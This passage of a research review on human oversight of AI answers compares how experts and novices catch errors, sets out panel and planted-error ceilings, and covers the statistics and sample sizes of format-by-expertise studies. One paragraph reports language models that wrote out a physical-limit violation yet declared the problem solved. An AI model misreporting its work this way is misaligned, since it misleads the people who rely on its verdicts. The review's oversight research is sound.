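But suppose the model is more accurate than the experts. It answers 96% of questions correctly, and experts judge 90% of its answers correctly. A novice who starts at 60% and then accepts every answer will score 96%, recovering 120% of the gap. The deference baseline is then higher than the expert ceiling, so gap recovered no longer measures oversight.

Experts could still be useful in that situation. Take 1,000 answers of which 40 are wrong, and give them to an expert with the same two rates as the medical clinicians, who accepted 92% of right answers and caught 44% of wrong ones. She would reject about 95 answers, of which about 18 would really be wrong. Her overall accuracy would be 90%, lower than the deference baseline of 96%. But if someone can re-examine 95 answers more thoroughly, she has found almost half of the errors. (This is generous to her, since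 the remaining errors of a better model are probably harder to spot.)

The share of wrong answers caught is therefore a more durable reference point than accuracy. Researchers can still measure how close novices come to experts on it, as long as they also report how many right answers each group rejects.

Two engineering studies from October 2026 suggest some caution about using the superior model as the new ceiling. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) describes problems whose stated data break a known physical limit, such as the limit for a beam, so the right response is to reject them. Three models rejected nearly all of the flawed versions, even when the data exceeded the limit by only 0.01%. Three others could calculate the limit precisely but accepted most of the large violations in the beam problems. In 27 replies, models wrote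 out the violation and then reported the problem as solved. These models evidently knew enough to reject the problems, but their verdicts would have been a poor standard for judging other verdicts.

### Alternatives to the single expert

Recchia and colleagues note that several clinicians together might have set a higher ceiling on the medical questions than one did. That depends on how the panel combines its judgments. If three clinicians judged independently, each with the same rates as the single clinician, a majority would catch only 42% of the flawed answers, slightly fewer than one clinician alone, because each member would miss a flaw more often than catch it. If the panel instead rejected every answer that any member rejected, it would catch 83% of the flawed answers and still accept 78% of the correct ones. Its accuracy on this set would be about 81%, close to the best model's.

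| Invented panel of three clinicians | Correct answers accepted | Flawed answers caught | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clinician | 92% | 44% | 58% |
| Majority decides | 98% | 42% | 57% |
| One objection is enough | 78% | 83% | 81% |

In practice the gain would be smaller, because doctors tend to miss the same difficult errors. A panel's verdict is also an odd standard for judging a single novice. If three experts can pool their judgments, three novices should be able to as well, and in Bowman and colleagues' study, voting raised accuracy on QuALITY from 76.8% to 86.0%.

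Researchers can avoid testing experts by planting errors themselves. They know the errors are there, so the ceiling is 100% in principle. Planting errors is also easy to do on a large scale. *FLAWS* (2025) used language models to insert errors into scientific papers, producing 713 pairs of a paper and a known error. But a perfect score may be out of reach. Recchia and colleagues gave a model both the correct and the flawed version of each GPQA solution and asked it to locate the first error. It agreed with the experts in only 74% of cases. In mathematics, where it is usually clearer which step is wrong, the figure was 93%. Even a judge who has the correct solution might not exceed these rates.

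Planted errors may also be easier or harder to notice than those that models make on their own. For example, an edited line can clash with the lines around it, while a model that has misunderstood a problem may be consistently wrong from start to finish. A format that helps novices find planted errors therefore still needs to be tested on natural ones.

*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) deals with a related problem, the judge who is suspicious of everything. It describes 30 pairs of problems in which one twin is sound and the other contains a planted flaw. The researchers counted how many sound twins each of 14 models solved and how many flawed twins it rejected. They also counted rejections of flawed twins in only those pairs whose sound twin the model had solved, and noted rejections that named a defect other than the planted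 one. The same scoring would work for people, and it would show whether novices using a new format had become better at finding errors or only more inclined to reject answers.

With formal proofs, the researcher doesn't need an expert to supply the upper limit either. A formal proof is written in a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. If the checking program works properly, its result is correct whatever the judges think. But the formal statement may not match the question someone asked, and a valid proof of the wrong statement doesn't answer that question. The Lojban questions had a similar weakness. A computer program had verified the grammar of every sentence offered as correct, including those in the 18 questions that one reviewer disputed. Also, most medical or legal answers have no formal version to check.

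Hiding information from the novices is still the easiest way to keep a ceiling above their scores. Bowman and colleagues in effect did this when they took the untimed readers of QuALITY as their reference. Better AI models cannot remove this gap, because the researcher decides who sees the text. A model that reads the story may eventually answer better than human readers do, but those readers will still do much better than people who haven't seen it. With this kind of ceiling, however, a study can measure only how well a format makes up for a missing text, not how well it makes up for missing training.

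## How differently do experts and novices judge the same AI answers?

Comparing the accuracy of experts and novices doesn't show whether they object to the same answers. To find out, a researcher has to show both groups the same AI answers in the same format. Several studies have done this, mostly in health, but few asked the judges whether an answer was right. More often they asked which of two answers was better or how trustworthy an answer seemed, and used the experts' own ratings as the standard of correctness.

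### Which answer is better?

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) tested whether an AI model could replace specialists in grading AI output. They wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answer each one. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer to each question in their field and explained why. Ten novices per field, recruited through Prolific, chose between the same answers. A third model, GPT-4, also judged each pair of answers, sometimes with an instruction to act as an expert in the field (an expert persona).

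| Agreement with GPT-4 about the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 80% | 80% |
| Novices, with the expert persona | 76% | 76% |
| Experts | 64% | 60% |
| Experts, with the expert persona | 68% | 64% |

GPT-4's choices were closer to the novices' than to the experts', and the persona moved them slightly towards the experts'. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that models pick up lay preferences because developers train them mostly on lay people's ratings. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) finds a similar pattern in law, with most models' answers closer to lay people's than to legal professionals' on the same questions.

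The persona's effect may be tiny. Every figure in the table is a multiple of 4%, as it would be if each group had a single verdict on each of 25 questions. If so, the persona changed the count by one question in each case, and the difference between 80% and 64% is 20 questions against 16, which is too small to be statistically significant. The researchers report p < 0.0001 for the differences between the groups, so their test probably treated ten people's choices on the same 25 questions as 250 independent observations.

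The table also doesn't show how often novices and experts agreed with each other. In dietetics, novices differed from GPT-4 on 20% of choices and experts on 36%. There were only two answers to choose from, so a novice and an expert who both differed from GPT-4 must have made the same choice. The two groups could therefore have agreed with each other between 44% and 84% of the time, depending on how often both differed from GPT-4 on the same pair of answers. The dietitians agreed among themselves 75% of the time, so they may have agreed with the novices more often than with each other.

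More importantly, these figures measure preference, not correctness. Nobody established which answers were right, and a judge forced to choose may have picked the better of two wrong answers. Some of the experts' reasons did concern errors. One dietitian called a claim about carbohydrates misleading, and a psychologist objected to an answer that suggested a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. But the experts also liked short answers, a kind tone and advice to see a professional. Those may be good reasons to prefer an answer, but they don't show that the expert caught an error that a novice missed.

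Judges who almost always prefer the same answer can still disagree about which answers contain errors. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators, described as a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert, compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to 70 questions about drug treatment. All three preferred the physician's answer at least 97% of the time.

| Answers flagged for a factual error | Beginner | Advanced | Expert |
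|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's | 45.7% | 32.9% | 55.7% |
| Physicians' | 5.7% | 7.1% | 17.1% |

Agreement about the errors was too low for the researchers to consider it reliable. The expert flagged the most errors, but the beginner flagged more of ChatGPT's answers than the advanced evaluator did. The expert also flagged more of the physicians' answers than anyone else, and so may have been stricter, more perceptive, or both. There was apparently only one person at each level, so the differences could also come from the individuals rather than their level of expertise.

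Szymanski and colleagues recommend keeping specialists involved in grading, and more recent results are consistent with that advice. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) tested whether models could distinguish complete medical answers from incomplete ones. The models scored between 0.49 and 0.66 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. With the models set to find 90% of the cases of interest, clinicians would still have had to review more than 90% of the answers.

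### Physicians and lay readers

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) compared experts and novices more directly. They took 30 posts from r/AskDocs, an online forum for medical questions, and had three models answer each one. Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them.

| Average rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
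|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Novices: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Novices: clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Novices: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

The physicians rated ChatGPT's answers clearly more accurate than the other two models' answers, while the novices trusted all three about equally. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that lay people found the models comparably good, which is true of trust but not of every measure in the table. The novices' average ratings for whether an answer gave clear steps to take differed by 0.71 points, more than the physicians' averages for accuracy, and put the models in the same order. The novices evidently noticed a difference between the models, but it had little effect on their trust.

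The two groups answered different questions. The novices were not asked whether an answer was accurate. They rated its trustworthiness, which their instructions defined as whether it sounded reliable and believable. A novice could therefore give a well-written answer a 4 for trustworthiness and still doubt that it was true.

The physicians' ratings were also an unreliable standard. On a scale where 1 is perfect reliability, their averaged ratings scored 0.49, about the same as the novices' 0.50. With ratings this unreliable, even a perfect underlying match would produce a correlation of only about 0.5. The correlation between novices' trust and physicians' accuracy ratings was 0.47 for Gemini's answers, close to that limit, but 0.03 for ChatGPT's and 0.12 for Claude's. The novices may therefore have tracked accuracy quite well for Gemini and hardly at all for ChatGPT and Claude, but 30 answers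 per model are too few to be confident.

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, asked lay people whether medical answers were valid, a question closer to verification. GPT-3 answered 150 questions from a telemedicine site, and four physicians said whether each answer was accurate ("yes," "maybe" or "no"). The researchers classed an answer as high accuracy if no physician said "no" and at most two said "maybe." The 96 lay people each judged ten answers, drawn from 30 high-accuracy AI answers, 30 low-accuracy AI answers and 30 answers by doctors.

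They called 95% of the high-accuracy answers valid, and 87% of the low-accuracy ones. They therefore rejected only 13% of the answers that the physicians had doubts about. Averaging the two rates of correct judgment (95% and 13%) gives 54%, when a judge who accepted everything would get 50%. (They accepted 81% of the doctors' own answers, fewer than in either AI group.)

The labels may make this performance look worse than it was. An answer counted as low accuracy if three physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes," so some of those answers may have been merely incomplete. Knowing the source may also have made the physicians stricter. In a further test, three of the four rated AI answers significantly lower than doctors' answers when they knew which were which, while six other physicians who didn't know the source found no significant difference. This doesn't prove bias, because the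 two groups were made up of different people, but a study that compares novices with experts should hide the source from both.

Studies comparing patients with their specialists found smaller differences. *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* reports that physicians considered doctors' answers about inflammatory bowel disease more accurate than ChatGPT's, while patients considered ChatGPT's slightly more accurate. Both groups thought ChatGPT's answers were more complete. In *Large Language Models as a Consulting Hotline for Patients With Breast Cancer*, patients gave each of three chatbot versions a median accuracy score of 5, while specialists gave them 5, 4 and 4. Yet both groups rated the same version significantly above the other two. In *Exploring ChatGPT effectiveness in addressing direct patient queries on colorectal cancer screening*, ten patients found every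 answer trustworthy, including those in the scenario where the experts' average accuracy score fell to 3.7.

Experts sometimes rate answers more favorably than non-experts do. *When AI speaks like a specialist* reports that specialists in inflammatory bowel disease gave answers an average accuracy score of 4.44, while clinicians from outside the specialty gave them 3.96. These scores combine human and ChatGPT answers, so they don't show how each group rated the AI answers alone. A plausible explanation is that specialists recognize correct but unusual recommendations, while other clinicians mark them down because they can't confirm them. Similarly, the Lojban expert's advantage over models in *FindTheFlaws* came mostly from accepting correct sentences that the models rejected.

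*Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) found that lay people who didn't know the source of legal advice were more willing to act on a model's advice than on a lawyer's. The model's advice was shorter, averaging 124 words to the lawyers' 170, but scored as more complex on a readability formula. Lawyers don't normally answer a legal problem in one paragraph, so the format may have put them at a disadvantage. The result covers only lay readers, and their willingness to act on advice doesn't show that it was right. A comparison of experts and novices would need lawyers to judge the same advice without knowing its source, and an answer that both sides of a dispute could accept as settled law.

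### Using an assistant during an exam

Patients and physicians usually differ in much more than medical knowledge. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, studied a more similar group, 16 people who all used the same customer-data software. Participants described their role and experience. The researchers then inferred how much someone in that role would know about each part of the software, with advice from experts on it. Each participant took two sets of eight certification exam questions, with ten minutes per set and an AI assistant to consult. For one set, the assistant adapted its answers to the person's level.

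Li and colleagues excluded three experts who never used the assistant, leaving five novices, four people of intermediate skill and four experts. The novices and intermediates mainly used the assistant to learn about things they were unsure of, while the experts mainly used it to check what they already believed. The researchers also observed that experts were more likely to recognize and ignore the assistant's false statements, which the others often failed to do.

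That last observation is what a study of verification should measure, but Li and colleagues give no counts to support it, so it isn't clear how many false statements each group saw or how many true statements the experts also ignored. The exam scores can't replace those counts. On questions where they consulted the ordinary assistant, experts scored 68.3% and novices 49.2%, but an expert who already knew the answer could score well without checking anything. Four experts with at most eight questions each are also too few for a precise comparison.

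The novices probably didn't score low because the assistant lacked good information. When choosing the exam questions, one of the researchers had removed any that they couldn't answer correctly with the assistant's help. The novices could presumably have gotten the right answers too, if they had known what to ask and which replies to believe.

### Errors that experts miss

Experts are themselves far from perfect at catching errors. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested this with an AI system that scores teaching videos. Twelve people from universities in Taiwan, all with a degree and teaching experience, scored 12 videos on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They first worked alone, then saw the system's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had secretly altered some of the system's scores by at least two points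 on a five-point scale, and 26 of these planted errors were usable.

The participants disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the system's sound scores. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those four points off. Since they saw about three times as many sound scores as planted errors, about 40% of their objections were to sound scores.

Participants rarely changed their own scores, doing so 21% of the time when the system's score was a planted error and 17% of the time when it was sound. Dong and colleagues take this to mean that people often recognize a bad score without acting on it. But an expert who thinks the system is wrong has a good reason to keep her own score, and keeping it is a mistake only if it was wrong and the system's score would have improved it. The system's unaltered scores did help on average, reducing participants' mean error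 from 0.87 to 0.73 points, though some of that gain could have come from scoring each video a second time.

These experts specialized in teaching, not necessarily in the subject of each video. One biology video wrongly placed the copying of DNA in prophase I, a stage of the cell division called meiosis. DNA is copied before meiosis begins. The system detected this mistake, which the researchers had not planted, but all 12 participants had accepted the explanation as essentially correct. One commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. By the definition used here, many of them were probably novices on that question, and a biology teacher would have been much more likely to catch the mistake.

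For the planted errors, however, subject knowledge should have mattered less, because Dong and colleagues kept only those that a person could verify from the video alone. The 44% therefore measures how well experienced teachers compare a score with evidence in front of them. No group without teaching experience did the same task, so the figure doesn't measure how much their experience helped.

Specialists working in their own field can also accept an AI system's mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer and sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

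| Of 736 decisions | Right with AI | Wrong with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 498 | 23 |
| Wrong alone | 110 | 105 |

The AI answers helped far more often than they hurt. But in 23 cases a physician gave up a correct decision, and in 105 others an incorrect one remained. The 23 reversals are only 4% of the decisions that were right at first, but that rate is the wrong measure of how well physicians resisted errors, since the AI was presumably right for most of those initially correct decisions. A fairer test would count only the cases in which the physician started out right and the AI was wrong.

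### What experts may be doing differently

Suppose an expert rejects a wrong answer that a novice accepts. The expert may have remembered a fact that contradicts it, or noticed that one of its steps is implausible even though she didn't know the right result. She may have known what to look up. Or she may have realized that she couldn't judge the answer and refused to approve it. The recorded rejection is the same in all four cases, but a novice would need different help in each to match the expert.

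The best evidence is for recall. The dietitians and psychologists in the preference experiment often justified their choices with information that neither answer contained, so they were plainly using knowledge of their own. GPT-4 mostly repeated parts of the question or the answers. The researchers didn't compare the experts' explanations with the novices', though, so the size of the experts' advantage over novices is unknown. The meiosis error is also evidence that recall matters, since attentive people with teaching experience missed it when they apparently didn't remember the relevant fact.

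Evidence that experts are better at spotting implausible steps is harder to find. The psychologist who objected to a diagnosis based on vague symptoms was criticizing an inference, and didn't need to know what the person really had. But this is one comment, and a sensible novice might have made it too. To isolate this skill, a researcher would need to give both groups wrong answers that nobody could refute from memory.

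Li and colleagues' study offers some evidence on whether experts know better what to look up. Novices sent the assistant an average of 17.6 queries, against 10.3 for the experts, and worded them more like the exam questions. Some copied the questions outright, although the instructions told them not to. Li and colleagues suggest that novices didn't know how to break the problems down. Time pressure could be another reason, since copying is quick and they had little more than a minute per question. Because these queries went to the assistant itself, they don't show whether experts would also be better at finding an independent source that contradicts it. The freelancers in *Confirmation bias* showed that access to sources alone doesn't give novices this skill.

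None of these comparisons has shown that experts are better than novices at recognizing when they can't judge an answer. All 12 EduPanel participants accepted the meiosis explanation, although one admitted being unable to judge it. In one of Shekar and colleagues' experiments, lay people did a different task, guessing whether a doctor or an AI system had written an answer. They were right about half the time, and their confidence was close to 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. No physicians did that task. The science validators for *FindTheFlaws* could decline a question, but most novices in these studies had to give a rating or a verdict on every answer, even if they knew they couldn't judge it.

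## How can a study tell whether a format helps both groups?

An expert who remembers the fact that refutes an answer doesn't need the format to supply it, but a novice may. The same format could therefore help novices a lot and experts little, or even distract experts and make them less accurate. To find out, a researcher has to estimate the format-by-expertise interaction from all four combinations of format and group. In the invented example, the new format raised novices' accuracy from 60% to 70% and experts' from 90% to 94%, so novices gained six percentage points more. But that subtraction ignores differences between individual judges and between answers, and another reasonable way of measuring the gains makes the experts' gain larger.

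### A model of the four cells

Researchers usually analyze right-or-wrong judgments with a model of odds. The odds of a correct judgment are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 90% accuracy means odds of 9 to 1. The natural logarithm of the odds, the log-odds, is 0 at 50% accuracy and has no upper or lower limit. The model is

log-odds of a correct judgment = b₀ + b₁ × format + b₂ × expert + b₃ × (format × expert) + judge + item,

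where "format" is 1 for the new format and 0 for the plain one, and "expert" is 1 for experts and 0 for novices.

In the example, b₀ is 0.41, the log-odds for novices with the plain format. The format's effect on novices is b₁ (0.44), and the experts' advantage over novices with the plain format is b₂ (1.79). The product of format and expert equals 1 only for experts with the new format, so b₃ is the format's effect on experts minus its effect on novices. This difference, called the interaction, is 0.11 here. If b₃ were zero, the format would change both groups' log-odds by the same amount.

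The last two terms are random effects, which treat the judges and items as samples from larger populations. The judge term is how much better or worse one person does than others in her group, and the item term is how easy or hard one answer is to judge. Without them, the analysis would treat twenty judgments by one cardiologist as if twenty cardiologists had made them, and the results would look more certain than they are.

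Researchers already fit models of this kind in neighboring fields. *Generics in science communication* (2026) describes one with the framing of a scientific claim in place of the output format, and with groups that include laypeople and scientists. The interaction between framing and expertise was statistically significant for all three outcomes (p = .012 or less). Differences between participants accounted for more of the variation than differences between claims, though both contributed.

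### Percentage points or log-odds?

| | Plain format | New format | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 60% | 70% | 10 | 0.44 | 25% |
| Experts | 90% | 94% | 4 | 0.55 | 40% |

Novices gain more than experts in percentage points but less in log-odds, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. An expert at 90% would have to reach 100% to match the novices' ten-point gain. In log-odds, each percentage point counts for more near 100%. A rise of 1 in log-odds takes a judge from 50% to 73%, but from 90% only to 96%.

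Even "no interaction" means different things on the two scales. Equal gains in percentage points would put the experts at 100% with the new format, while equal gains in log-odds would put them at 93.3%. Grossmann (2025) points out in *The Problem with Interactions* that, with a large enough sample, a null result under one model becomes a real effect under another.

The choice of scale should depend on the decision. Rohrer and Arslan (2021), in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, imagine a company that tests a mentoring program during a pandemic. Mentoring lowers the share of employees who quit from 46.0% to 32.1% among those who work on site, and from 4.5% to 1.1% among those who work remotely. The effect is larger for on-site workers in percentage points, but larger for remote workers in log-odds. A company that wants to prevent as many resignations as possible now should use percentage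 points and mentor the on-site workers. Log-odds may be the better guide if the company expects on-site quitting to fall to normal levels after the pandemic.

A hospital that wants to prevent as many wrong judgments as possible should use percentage points. Per 10,000 answers, the new format prevents 1,000 wrong judgments by novices and 400 by experts. Log-odds are more useful for predicting how the format will perform on harder or easier questions. If harder questions lowered the experts' accuracy to 75%, a log-odds gain of 0.55 would raise it to 84%, an increase of nine points instead of four. This prediction assumes that the log-odds gain stays the same on harder questions, which only a test on such questions could confirm.

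Log-odds can also mislead. A judge who flips a coin on every answer is right half the time, but the model above treats 50% as the middle of the scale rather than the bottom. Suppose that each judge either knows whether an answer is right or flips a coin. Novices at 60% then know 20% of the answers and novices at 70% know 40%, while experts go from knowing 80% to knowing 88%. In log-odds of knowing, novices gain 0.98 and experts 0.61, so novices again gain more. Domingue et al. (2022) discuss this general problem, in which an interaction estimate is wrong because the model's assumptions don't fit the way the outcome was measured.

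Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) explain in *On the interpretation of removable interactions* that a researcher can make many interactions disappear by stretching or compressing the scale, but not those that cross over. If a format raises novices' accuracy from 60% to 70% and lowers experts' from 94% to 90%, it helps novices and harms experts on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order. A claim that a format harms experts is therefore easier to defend than a claim that it helps them less than novices. When a format helps both groups, researchers should report each group's accuracy with and without it, and the gains on both scales, as Rohrer and Arslan recommend for results of this kind.

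### Significant for novices, not significant for experts

Testing the format separately in each group does not test the interaction between format and expertise. If the gain is statistically significant for novices but not for experts, the difference between the two gains may still not be significant, so the result does not show that the format helps only novices. Gelman and Stern (2006) make this point in the title of their paper, *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*.

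Suppose a study with 300 independent judgments in each cell finds exactly the accuracies in the example. The novices' gain has a p-value of .01 and the experts' gain has a p-value of .07, so only the novices' gain is significant at the usual 5% level. But a test of the difference between the two gains gives p = .18, so the data are compatible with a format that helps both groups equally.

The problem also affects results far from the threshold. In the blog post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman compares p = .005, which most researchers would call strong evidence, with p = .2, which most would ignore. If the two values came from identical experiments, the estimates would differ by only about 1.1 standard errors of their difference, which chance alone could easily produce.

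Because experts are scarce, comparisons of experts and novices are especially vulnerable to the mistake of comparing the significance of two effects instead of testing the difference between them. A smaller expert group makes the estimate of the experts' gain less precise, so the gain may not be statistically significant even when the format helps experts as much as novices. The mistake is common among professional scientists. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, reviewed 513 papers from five leading journals and found 78 that tested the difference properly and 79 that compared significance instead. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026), a study of how to order explanations of recommendations, states that it tested the interaction rather than "comparing significance patterns".

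### How many judgments does it take?

The usual target for a study's size is 80% power, which means that if the effect is real, the study has an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. At the 5% level, the true effect then has to be about 2.8 times its standard error, as Gelman explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). The interaction combines four accuracies, each with its own random error. With n independent judgments in each cell,

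standard error = √[(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.94 × 0.06) / n] = √(0.596 / n).

For a six-point interaction, 2.8 standard errors must equal 0.06, which gives n ≈ 1,300 judgments per cell. The whole study needs about 5,200 judgments, half of them from experts. Detecting the novices' ten-point gain alone would take about 350 judgments per cell.

Gelman's estimate that detecting an interaction takes 16 times as much data as detecting the average effect applies when the interaction is half as large as that effect. The average gain here is seven points, so the interaction would be a difference of 3.5 points between the groups. Detecting the average gain takes about 240 judgments per cell, while detecting that difference takes about 3,800. Small studies also exaggerate the interactions they do find. With 300 judgments per cell, an estimate must exceed 8.7 points to be significant,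 so if the true interaction is six points, any significant result in the right direction would overstate it by at least 45%.

The log-odds interaction is far harder to detect, because 0.11 is a small difference and log-odds near the ceiling are hard to estimate. Detecting it would take about 23,000 judgments per cell. With 1,300 per cell, a study would probably find a significant interaction in percentage points but not in log-odds.

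These figures assume independent judgments, but someone who judges one answer correctly tends to judge others correctly too. Suppose each person judges 20 answers in only one format, and any two of their judgments have a correlation of 0.05. The required number then rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, to about 2,500 judgments per cell. This requires 127 people per cell, or about 250 experts in total.

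Recruiting that many people is feasible when they need no special training. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices online with advice from an AI system. Finding 240 specialists in contract law would be much harder.

### Making the most of a few experts

A study can use fewer expert judgments if it collects more novice judgments. Experts near the ceiling give similar results from one judgment to the next, so it takes fewer judgments to estimate their gain precisely than to estimate the novices' gain. With 600 expert and 2,100 novice judgments per format, the study has the same power as with 1,300 from each group, and this reduces the total number of expert judgments across the two formats from 2,600 to 1,200. Below about 320 expert judgments per format, the experts' gain is too uncertain for the study to reach that power,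 however many novice judgments it collects.

Researchers can also have every expert use both formats, which is called a crossover design. Thirty experts who each judge 20 answers in the plain format and 20 in the new one would provide the 1,200 judgments. Each expert's results in one format are then compared with their own results in the other, so differences in overall skill between experts no longer matter much.

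Experts should not judge the same answer twice, because they might remember their first verdict. The researcher can divide the answers into two sets, A and B, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers and similar difficulty. Half of the experts see set A in the plain format and set B in the new one, and the other half see the reverse. Within each half, some start with the plain format and some with the new one, which makes four schedules. Every answer then appears in both formats, and each format comes first for some experts and second for others, so the researcher won't mistake an easier set or growing fatigue for an effect of the format. Novices should follow the same four schedules.

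What judges learn from one format may still affect how they use the other. Someone who has seen highlighted evidence may start to look for evidence in plain answers too, which would make highlighting look less useful than it is. If experts learn this faster than novices, balancing the order won't remove the bias. Comparing only the answers each person saw in their first format avoids the bias but loses most of the benefit of the crossover.

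The format may also help some people much more than others. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated how well they understood charts about an AI system's decisions, with and without a written explanation. The explanations raised the ratings by 0.35 points on average, but this effect varied between people, with a standard deviation of 0.49 points. If the effects followed a bell curve, about a quarter of the participants would have felt they understood less with the explanation. These are self-ratings, but gains in accuracy could vary just as widely. The model can allow for this with another random effect for how much the format helps each judge.

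When a format helps some experts more than others, a researcher gains less by asking a few experts to judge more answers. Suppose the format's true effect varies between experts with a standard deviation of five points. Ten experts who judge 120 answers each provide as many judgments as thirty who judge 40, but with only ten experts, no number of novices would bring the study to 80% power. *Power, Dominance, and Constraint* gives the same general advice, that recruiting more people increases power most. A study also needs enough different answers, because a format that suits ten particular answers may not suit others, however many people judge those ten.

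In the design with two specialties, cardiologists and oncologists would each see both formats on questions from both fields. Every physician would then provide data for all four combinations of format and expertise, which makes efficient use of the few physicians available.

### Choosing the answers

The answers should be easy enough that novices score above chance and hard enough that experts make mistakes. If experts already judge every plain answer correctly, no format can improve their accuracy. If novices only guess, even a good format might fail to help them because they don't understand the material.

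In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) wanted participants who could follow an explanation but couldn't solve the problem themselves. They recruited high school graduates to judge AI answers to questions from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants who saw only the answer were right 53.8% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Experts might have needed harder questions, on which these novices would probably have done no better than guessing.

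When no single difficulty level suits both groups, a study can include answers that range widely in difficulty. Experts might score 70% on the hardest answers and novices 70% on the easiest. If the format then raises novices to 80% and experts to 75%, novices gain more on any reasonable scale, because both groups started at 70%. However, the groups are judging different answers, and the format may work better on easy ones. This comparison is therefore best used as a check on the main analysis, in which both groups judge the same answers.

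Researchers can use a pilot test to find suitable answers, but they should then measure both groups with new judges. If they keep only the answers that several pilot experts got wrong, some of those errors will have come from carelessness or bad luck. The same experts would then score higher if they judged those answers again, even if the format didn't help.

### Right and wrong answers separately

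A format can raise accuracy just by making judges more willing to accept answers, so the researcher should estimate the interaction separately for right and wrong answers. For example, in a study by Palod and colleagues, one group saw the model's reasoning trace, the long text it generated before answering, and another saw arguments for and against the answer. Both groups were right 60.4% of the time.

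| Format | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 47% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 45% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% |

The trace seems to have made people more trusting, while the arguments on both sides helped with both kinds of answer. But with 25 people per format and four wrong answers each, the eight-point difference in the last column could easily be due to chance.

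Mishra and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their AI system combined two assessments of a car's price, one based on photographs and the other on specifications. When participants could see that the two agreed, they followed the combined advice more often, although the researchers had made it 75% reliable whether or not the assessments agreed. Seeing the agreement didn't help participants detect wrong advice.

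Analyzing right and wrong answers separately requires more judgments. To detect a six-point interaction in catching errors, the researcher needs 1,300 judgments of wrong answers in each cell if the rejection rates resemble the accuracies in the example. When 20% of the answers are wrong, that takes 6,500 judgments per cell. Making half of the answers wrong reduces the number to 2,600, but judges may become more suspicious than they would be with a real system.

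### Beyond accuracy

If experts score 94% in both formats, the new format may still have helped them by halving the time they need to reach a verdict, which would let a hospital check twice as many answers. Which group saves more time can depend on how the saving is measured. If novices go from 300 seconds to 240 and experts from 100 to 60, novices save more seconds but experts save a larger share of their time. Researchers often compare proportions by analyzing the logarithm of response times, as in *When fast logic meets slow belief*, a study of reasoning. A manager who pays by the hour would want to know how many seconds were saved. By either measure, a faster verdict is an improvement only if accuracy hasn't fallen.

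Confidence can also change while accuracy stays the same. In *Confirmation bias*, participants gave a probability for each possible answer, and the researchers used the log-odds of the probability given to the correct one. An expert who moves from 90% to 99% on the correct answer is right both times, but the log-odds rise from 2.2 to 4.6. This measure also penalizes confidence in a wrong answer, which a plain confidence rating would not. A probability of 100% has infinite log-odds, so the researcher needs to set a limit in advance, and that limit affects experts most if they use the ends of the scale more often.

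The most useful additional outcome to measure for oversight is probably whether the judge found the actual error. Experts who reject nearly every flawed answer may still point to the wrong step in some of them, so a format could still help them improve. Guessing is also less of a problem, since a novice who picks one step at random from ten will be right only 10% of the time. To keep the comparison fair, judges should mark the faulty sentence the same way in both formats. If only the new format has numbered steps, judges may do better with it just because "step 7" is easier to report than a sentence in the middle of a paragraph.

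## Do formats that help novices also help experts?

Researchers have compared experts and novices with and without extra help from a machine on trivia questions, chest X-rays and circuit boards. In each case some form of help seems to have raised both groups' accuracy, but the studies differ on which group gained more. All of these experiments took place before 2025, and none used answers written by a large language model. They are outdated as tests of AI systems but still useful for what they show about people, who have presumably changed less.

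### A quiz with a computer teammate

In *What can AI do for me?*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019) used the trivia game Quizbowl. Each question appears one word at a time, with the hardest clues first, and a player can interrupt at any moment to answer. Players gain ten points for a right answer and lose five for a wrong one, so they have to weigh speed against accuracy.

Every player had a computer teammate, a search program that looked for the Wikipedia page or old quiz question that best matched the words shown so far. It updated its guesses every four words, and the player could use them or ignore them. The researchers could add three kinds of help:

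- a list of the program's top ten guesses with their scores
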